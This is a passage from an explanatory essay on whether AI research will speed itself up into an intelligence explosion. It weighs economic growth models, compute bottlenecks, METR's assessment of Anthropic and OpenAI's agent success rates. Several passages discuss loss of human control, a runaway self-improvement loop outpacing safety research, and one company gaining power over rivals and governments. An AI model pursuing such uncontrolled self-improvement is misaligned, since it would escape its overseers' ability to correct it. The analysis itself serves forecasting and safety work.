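Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a much bigger test in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. They agreed that if companies develop and deploy such a system within a decade, by about 2035, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. But they regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a laboratory's claim to have built it would not be enough.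 The test would also come too late for people who fear losing control of AI within three years.

The joint statement also shows that high benchmark scores can't decide between the two views. Both groups thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, so the high scores of 2026 are roughly what both expected to be possible. They disagreed about how much one can infer about real work from such scores, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

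Both groups also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which already looks too cautious. By November 2026, Williams could cite a computer-checked proof that appeared to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, and a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found while working with Claude. Mathematics isn't an experimental science, and a person helped with the second proof, but progress in this area was still faster than either group seems to have expected.

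Narayanan has also changed his position on self-improvement. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to achieving it, and admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody did. By July 2026 he was calling self-improvement achievable in the laboratory. He now says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

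Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly off. They describe the gradual path as their median outcome and give no probabilities, so a person could agree with them and still give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance.

### Williams's responsible scepticism

Dan Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics, as he uses the term, admit that AI is improving rapidly, don't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete and don't confidently predict that deep learning will soon hit a wall. He counts Narayanan and Pinker among them.

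Like Thorstad, Williams starts by placing the burden of proof on those who predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history, because such a change is unlikely before considering the evidence. But he is more willing than Thorstad to let recent evidence outweigh this initial doubt.

Suppose someone gives the superintelligence perspective a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the perspective is true as if it is false. Their probability should rise to about 17%. They would still think the perspective is probably wrong, but they could no longer ignore it. The starting figure and the strength of the evidence are both matters of judgement, so two careful people could arrive at 3% and 60%.

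Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and even the best of them don't count against the direction of change. Since the superintelligence perspective might be right about the speed too, he wants that possibility to weigh heavily in collective decisions.

That puts Williams closer to some of the people alarmed about AI than "scepticism" implies. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, and added that they might not. He and Williams disagree about the probability, but both think governments and companies should act on a forecast that may be wrong.

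### Cowen's slow takeoff and Karpathy's decade

The economist Tyler Cowen is another of the responsible sceptics Williams links to. In a February 2025 blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he argued that the more productive AI becomes, the more the remaining human bottlenecks matter. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, the speed of drug approval becomes the main constraint. Government, education and health care also make up much of the economy, and they change slowly even when better methods exist.

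Cowen estimated at the time that AI might add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Over 40 years, that would make an economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise have been. Two months after the post, he said he thought OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI. This didn't conflict with his view of the economy, because his argument never depended on AI being unintelligent.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. His reason was that AI agents could not yet learn continuously on the job or use computers well enough to replace an employee. He had learned at Tesla that a good demonstration is far from a dependable product, because raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and each further nine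 takes as much again.

Karpathy said in the interview that coding agents had been little help with a recent project. He soon changed his mind, and by January 2026 he was reporting that agents did about 80% of his coding. This shows how quickly an expert's impression of AI's weaknesses can go out of date, though it doesn't refute a forecast of AGI around 2035, since programming is only one part of what he thinks AGI requires. Karpathy also regarded ten years as optimistic, and it is considerably earlier than the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

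### Whether an explosion would make much difference

Another argument is that an intelligence explosion is possible but people spend too much time debating it. In 2023, leading language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, AI was apparently solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Almost nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at the present rate, AI may surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even without one.

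Steady progress could also feel sudden to the people it affects. Businesses adopt a tool once it is good enough to be worth the money, and productivity in the occupations that use it may then jump. As AI improves smoothly, it could reach that point in one occupation after another, disrupting each in turn rather than the whole economy at once.

On this argument, slowing AI down would not prevent an explosion. If AI were going to reach the necessary level in 2032, halving the rate of progress from 2027 would delay that until 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and Vinge argued in 1993 that competition between countries and companies would make a halt impossible.

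This is a persuasive reason to worry about AI even without an explosion, but a less persuasive reason to stop asking whether one is coming. Five more years could matter enormously to people trying to make AI safe. An explosion inside one company could also put it far ahead of its rivals and of any government, whereas steady progress gives others time to catch up and to notice mistakes. Even on this argument, safety research might keep pace with steady progress but would fall behind an explosion, so the value of a slowdown depends partly on which people should expect.

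### Amara's law

People who take a middle position often cite Amara's law, which says that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The saying comes from Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Kurzweil's account of the internet bubble makes the same point. In 2024, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that people were overhyping AI in the near term and still underestimating what it would do later.

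The saying is hard to refute without dates. Its defenders can say that the short run isn't over if AI has changed little by 2030, or that the long run came early if AI has changed everything by then. In 2025, Hassabis expected AGI within five to ten years, so his "long run" could begin early in the decades of diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

It also matters whose expectations the law describes, because company leaders, researchers and the public disagree widely. People also remember the law because of technologies that eventually succeeded. Supersonic passenger flight disappointed people in the short run and then disappeared, so early disappointment is not a sign that greater success will follow.

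A useful version of Amara's law would give numbers that can be checked, such as "AI will do less than 10% of paid work in 2030 and more than half in 2050". Without such numbers, the law is compatible with nearly every view of the singularity, including the view that it will happen in 2035.

### Objections from both sides

Some sceptics think this middle view concedes too much. Narayanan and Kapoor presented their essay as a follow-up to their book *AI Snake Oil*, but Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, observes that calling AI "normal" is a very different rhetorical move from calling it snake oil. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has been setting the terms of debate for years, and that critics should contest its framing rather than its probabilities. On this view, a critic who argues over whether superintelligence will take five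 years or fifty has already accepted the companies' picture of what they are building.

The objection is a fair warning about whom journalists choose to interview, but it leaves open how fast AI will improve. A computer-checked proof is correct no matter who profits from it. And people who refuse to discuss probabilities still have to decide how much to prepare.

People who expect an explosion object that "gradual" may still mean a few years. *AI 2027* also predicts continuous progress, but at a fast pace. If AI can complete tasks that take a person a working day, about 8 hours, and that length doubles every four months, it would reach tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, after eight doublings, or 32 months. Progress would be smooth throughout, but by the end most institutions would hardly have finished studying the first year's systems.

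AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. It predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and end with models so capable that claims about what AI "can't possibly do" become irrelevant. *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to how much AI progress depends on real-world use. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress requires constant feedback from real-world use. If AI can learn most of what it needs from simulations and a company's own work, the speed limits they describe will slow its gains in capability much less than they expect, though hospitals and courts could still be slow to use it.

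*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the essay wrong. The name probably makes the view sound more comforting than it is. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting a continuous path over the next few decades to AGI or something very like it, with machines able to replace people in much of what they do. Its author doubts that even the Industrial Revolution is a big enough comparison, because when machines replaced people's muscles, people could still earn a living with their brains.

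## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Most people on both sides agree that AI now helps to build better AI, but they disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. That depends on the returns to research, meaning how much progress a given increase in effort produces as researchers use up the easier ideas. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says the answer depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

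### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth model

Bostrom's ratio, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, covers both sides of this question but puts no numbers on either. Economists give each side a formula. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, which doubles when a company needs only half the computing power to train an equally capable model. Let *S* be research effort. Then, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

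growth rate of *A* ∝ *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

λ measures how much growth increases with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and a lower λ means that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate a team of fixed size can produce halves each time the software doubles.

With a fixed team, growth slows whenever β is above zero. But suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *S* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

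In this model, Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance, which gives exponential growth, has λ and β both equal to 1, so *r* is exactly 1. In his faster case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes β zero. Ideas then never get harder to find in percentage terms, which explains why Thorstad wanted much better evidence for this case.

The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

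| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 21 months | 121 months |

When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. No real process can do that, so the model must break down before then. By the 25th doubling, the software would already be 17 million times as good as at the start and would have to double again in less than a week. Long before that, companies would probably be limited by the time it takes to train a model or by the minimum computing power that any method needs.

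An *r* below 1 rules out a runaway process but still allows very large change. A loop with an *r* of 0.8 gradually slows down, but it still produces a thousandfold gain in about ten years with no additional chips or human researchers.

The size of β matters too. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the 46 months become 90. These values may be more realistic, because with a λ of 1.2, doubling the effort more than doubles the growth rate.

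### Estimates of the returns

During steady growth, *r* is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of research effort, so researchers can estimate *r* from history.

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that reported the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law. Effort doubled just over four times in 43 years, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of capacity. That puts *r* at around 5, even though ideas about chips became much harder to find.

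In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked at AI papers from 1983 to 2023 and found that the average numbers of citations and co-authors had risen, which suggests that researchers need more accumulated knowledge to make progress. This too is evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, which requires only that β be smaller than λ.

Direct estimates for software are much less certain. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), studies by Epoch AI's Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought both find that software progress would not accelerate without some further feedback. In the model's terms, β is above zero for software as well. Eth and Davidson conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if AI supplies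 that feedback, the loop could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

Cunningham and eight other economists put *r* at about 1. They use one estimate that software efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Each doubling of effort then produces one doubling of software quality, which puts *r* exactly at the threshold.

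This estimate is very sensitive to the figure used for software efficiency. The paper lists several other figures, and the table shows the *r* each would imply if research effort still tripled every year. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
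| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The loop would die out quickly at the lowest value and lead to an extremely fast explosion at the highest. The estimates that cover all of training are higher, which supports people who expect an explosion, but outsiders have little reliable information about how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024.

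Karthik Tadepalli reaches a similar result in a different way in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He separates improvements in capability, which let AI take over more of the tasks in AI research, from improvements in efficiency, which let it get more done per chip on the tasks it has already taken over. In his model, an explosion needs both, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is improving at about the minimum rate needed.

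Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each uncertain number at random from its plausible range, and 49% of them produced an explosion. That figure mainly reflects how little anybody knows about the inputs, rather than a forecast of even odds. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

So far we have treated *S* as a single quantity, but AI research needs chips as well as researchers. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. Better software could increase a company's number of automated researchers much faster than anyone can build chips, so the computing needed for experiments is an obvious candidate for the kind of bottleneck Thorstad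 describes.

How much this matters depends on how well researchers can replace computing power, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when one input easily replaces another. The table shows how much total research effort grows if a company adds researchers but no chips, assuming that researchers and computing power start out equally important.

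| How well researchers replace computing power | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity ½) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

In the first row, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the effort, so an explosion would end almost as soon as it began. In the second, effort grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. This halves *r*, so a loop that seemed to have an *r* of 1.2 really has 0.6 and fizzles out. The third row is the only one in which the computing shortage matters less as the number of researchers grows.

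Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which row is right. They modelled progress as the joint product of research labour and research computing, then used changes in their relative prices to estimate how easily one replaces the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One problem is the quality of the data. Another is that nobody knows whether companies need more computing power for experiments as their main training runs get bigger.

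This uncertainty affects the most common reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of software quality halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and the shortage never gets worse. The reply is much weaker if small experiments aren't enough and researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, because those keep growing.

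Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only when a company has a lot of computing power to use with them. Cunningham and colleagues show how limited computing power could stall progress, using a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by either software quality or training computing power, whichever is smaller. If training computing power is 100 and software quality rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Further software improvements then achieve nothing until the company gets more chips.

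Dwarkesh Patel gives another reply in a November 2026 essay that Smith quotes. He argues that AI already works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop for nights or weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. Like Christiano, he compares AI research to mathematics, where he credits AI's success to persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

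Being able to connect ideas might ease the computing bottleneck, because a researcher who predicts results well needs fewer experiments. Working faster doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed. If research labour is a poor substitute for computing power, 50 times as much labour still gives less than twice the effective research effort.

Data could be a bottleneck too. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, which companies may not be able to produce as fast as they can add AI researchers. Other researchers have found that most algorithmic progress lets models make better use of their data. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

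Whitfill and Cunningham weighed these obstacles in a July note published by METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right, since the best attempt to measure the most serious bottleneck was inconclusive.

The number of chips can also grow over several years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. This could help sustain growth that software alone could not. This loop would be slower than one based on software alone, because companies would have to earn or borrow the money and then build the chips and data centres.

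### The strength of the loop in 2026

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how strong the loop is today. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if progress would keep getting faster even though companies added no human researchers and no chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software quality) > 1

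They put *r* at 1. They use 6.5 for the third number, because models have gained about 6.5 points on Epoch's capability index (ECI) each time training compute rose by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

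To estimate the actual figure, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The economists conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

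By this calculation, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. He and the economists agree that the loop is too weak, but the two-thirds increase implied by the economists' figure could come after another model or two, while the increase Naam thinks is needed would be much further off.

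The 9% figure could be too high for two reasons. It relies on employees' own estimates, which the economists think are very likely too generous, and it counts only the help AI gives people, although research also needs computing power. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would fall to about 4%.

The figure could also be too low for the present, because it averages over 16 points. If all of Claude's real help came during the last eight points, the figure for those points is 19%, well above the threshold. The economists stress that the response is probably increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find them far more useful than before.

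The threshold could also change. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, the implied *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough. The calculation helps show which numbers matter, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the loop is too weak. METR describes the estimates as "very loose" in its note on the paper.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 60% strength, each improvement from outside the loop, such as one that new chips make possible, leads to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 improvements in total, by the same sum as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Growth in chips and staff would eventually produce 2.5 times as much software progress as it would without the loop. So the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic could be real, and largely due to AI, without being the start of a runaway process.

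The economists' result is also compatible with Forethought's, because Cunningham and colleagues describe research that people still direct with AI's help, while Eth and Davidson describe what would follow if AI automated the research. Full automation would make the second number in the condition much larger, and people who forecast an explosion in 2027 are mostly forecasting that change.

Even a loop above the threshold may take time to have much effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive, since a company first has to train a model and put it to work. It also allows for some of the gain being lost along the way.

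### Acceleration that runs out

The loop could pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others. If training needs two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves. Progress then depends on the process that AI can't improve. Other improvements have a limit. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

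*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, so an early burst of discoveries is weak evidence of how many will follow. Andrej Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao are among those who have noticed AI in frontier research quickly making the discoveries within its reach.

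METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, but made only small contributions. They had a budget of up to $10,000, which would have paid people for about four 1% gains. This is evidence that the remaining improvements were hard for AI, though METR called its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

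Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, gives a reason to expect this in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without making the model worse at anything else. He compares the present excitement to that about "AutoML" between 2017 and 2022, when researchers hoped to automate the design of neural networks. The comparison is only partly fair, because AutoML searched through options that people had specified, while today's agents can write new code. But his point about single scores fits the speedrun, a contest with one clear score that should have suited the agents well.

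An acceleration could also stay confined to one kind of work. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think a runaway process in such "narrow" abilities is more likely in the near term than one in the broad abilities the economy needs. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson takes up Chalmers's open question of whether AI that excels in a few key areas would become good at everything else. He doubts that gains mostly in mathematics and coding would soon change society much. A narrow acceleration might still spread if, for example, AI researchers discovered how to make models learn new jobs from very little experience.

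### Garicano and Imas on the cost of progress

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published the analysis *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last. They also estimated a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

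Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Garicano and Imas also found companies raising their spending and other inputs faster than before, which seems to account for a large part of the speed-up. Garicano and Imas do not settle what share AI contributed. METR, by contrast, judged that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the explanation, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

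If Garicano and Imas are right about spending, the loop is weaker than the recent pace of progress suggests, because companies can't keep increasing their budgets at an ever faster rate. Their finding about ideas does less to rule out an explosion, because nearly everyone already expected β to be above zero, and it was above zero for chips too. An explosion depends mainly on whether β is larger than λ.

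The rising cost of each unit of progress also depends on how progress is measured. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5, one more ECI point takes about 17% more computing power if software quality stays the same. Each point therefore costs more than the last unless software or chips improve fast enough to compensate, even if researchers find new ideas as easily as ever.

### The data that would settle *r*

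To estimate *r*, researchers need the growth rates of software quality and of research effort. They work out software quality by subtracting from a model's improvement what extra computing power alone would have achieved, but for recent models they have to guess the computing power. If companies published the training computing behind every model released since 2024, estimates of yearly efficiency gains would probably span a narrower range than the current 1.5-fold to tenfold. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that efficiency data would reduce the uncertainty more than anything else.

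Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. From these figures and the computing power that went into each model, one could work out how much of the improvement came from better methods.

Measuring research effort would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these. Figures for total spending would also help if companies adjusted them for prices, since computing gets cheaper every year while researchers' salaries don't.

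A company could test how well researchers can substitute for computing power by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. This experiment would be expensive, so the economists suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing power is only a weak bottleneck.

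All of this would measure *r* as it was while people did most of the research. Dividing one growth rate by the other also works only while progress is steady, and it can't distinguish a high λ from a low β. In the model, the growth rate of software quality changes at a rate equal to λ times the growth rate of effort minus β times the growth rate of quality. Researchers could therefore work out λ and β separately using figures from before and after the jump in AI-run research that began in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the returns outside steady growth among their next tasks, but the companies hold most of the figures they would need.

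## What measurements inside AI companies show

Some of the figures economists need to estimate *r* are now public, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released or shared internal data in the second half of 2026. People who expect an explosion usually start with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Sceptics prefer OpenAI's records, in which agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both findings could be right, since the first measures a company's rate of progress and the second measures how often agents complete individual tasks.

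### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

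Using the AECI, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, while 2.9 would mean progress is nearly three times as fast as before.

The figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 might better describe its own progress. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If he is right, some of that acceleration should disappear now that Anthropic has caught up.

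The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic published a figure of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and then about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Estimates would rise like this if the acceleration were real, but with only three models, one unusually good score could change the trend noticeably.

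METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times and AI causes 80% of it, AI has raised the pace by about a third (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). That would still be important, but much less than a doubling.

METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement at other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

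Chalmers's problem with units of intelligence also affects the AECI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say how fast AI is improving without a scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. If a company gains ten points every year, the index shows no acceleration, but the time horizon goes from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16, a gain of 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second. Progress that is "twice as fast" on the AECI may therefore not be twice as fast in whatever people ultimately care about.

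Anthropic's own reports had been less definite than METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and then called it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

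Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks from METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. Those data would help most in estimating *r*. METR says it saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy.

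### What staff say about their own speed

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

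METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in May about a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not automate research. The survey had few respondents and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. Staff surveys can therefore understate how much AI is doing as well as overstate it.

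OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as productive, which is far below twelve times. The two figures come from different companies and models, and OpenAI's may be too low because people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues. Still, OpenAI's question is better, because asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder than asking them for a multiplier.

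Another possible measure is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. If coding contributed a third of the value of research, for example, output would rise with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code would give twice the output. His argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because agents can easily write more code than a job needs. Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree and that Claude, but no second person, checked the mathematics.

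### Time horizons in METR's November update

METR's original time-horizon tests had become too easy to measure the best models well. The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do several of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee argues that this interval was too wide to show whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

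*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

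That is still the tenfold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* gave in early 2026. The slowdown it predicted hadn't come by November, which gives some support to people who expect fast progress.

It's less clear how far the trend applies outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in those two fields. AI companies have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on another test, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could easily have missed a change.

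### OpenAI's record of real assignments

OpenAI looks at the work its researchers give to coding agents, rather than at tasks prepared for a benchmark, and estimates how often the agents finish that work without help. Its *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

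The rates vary a lot by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
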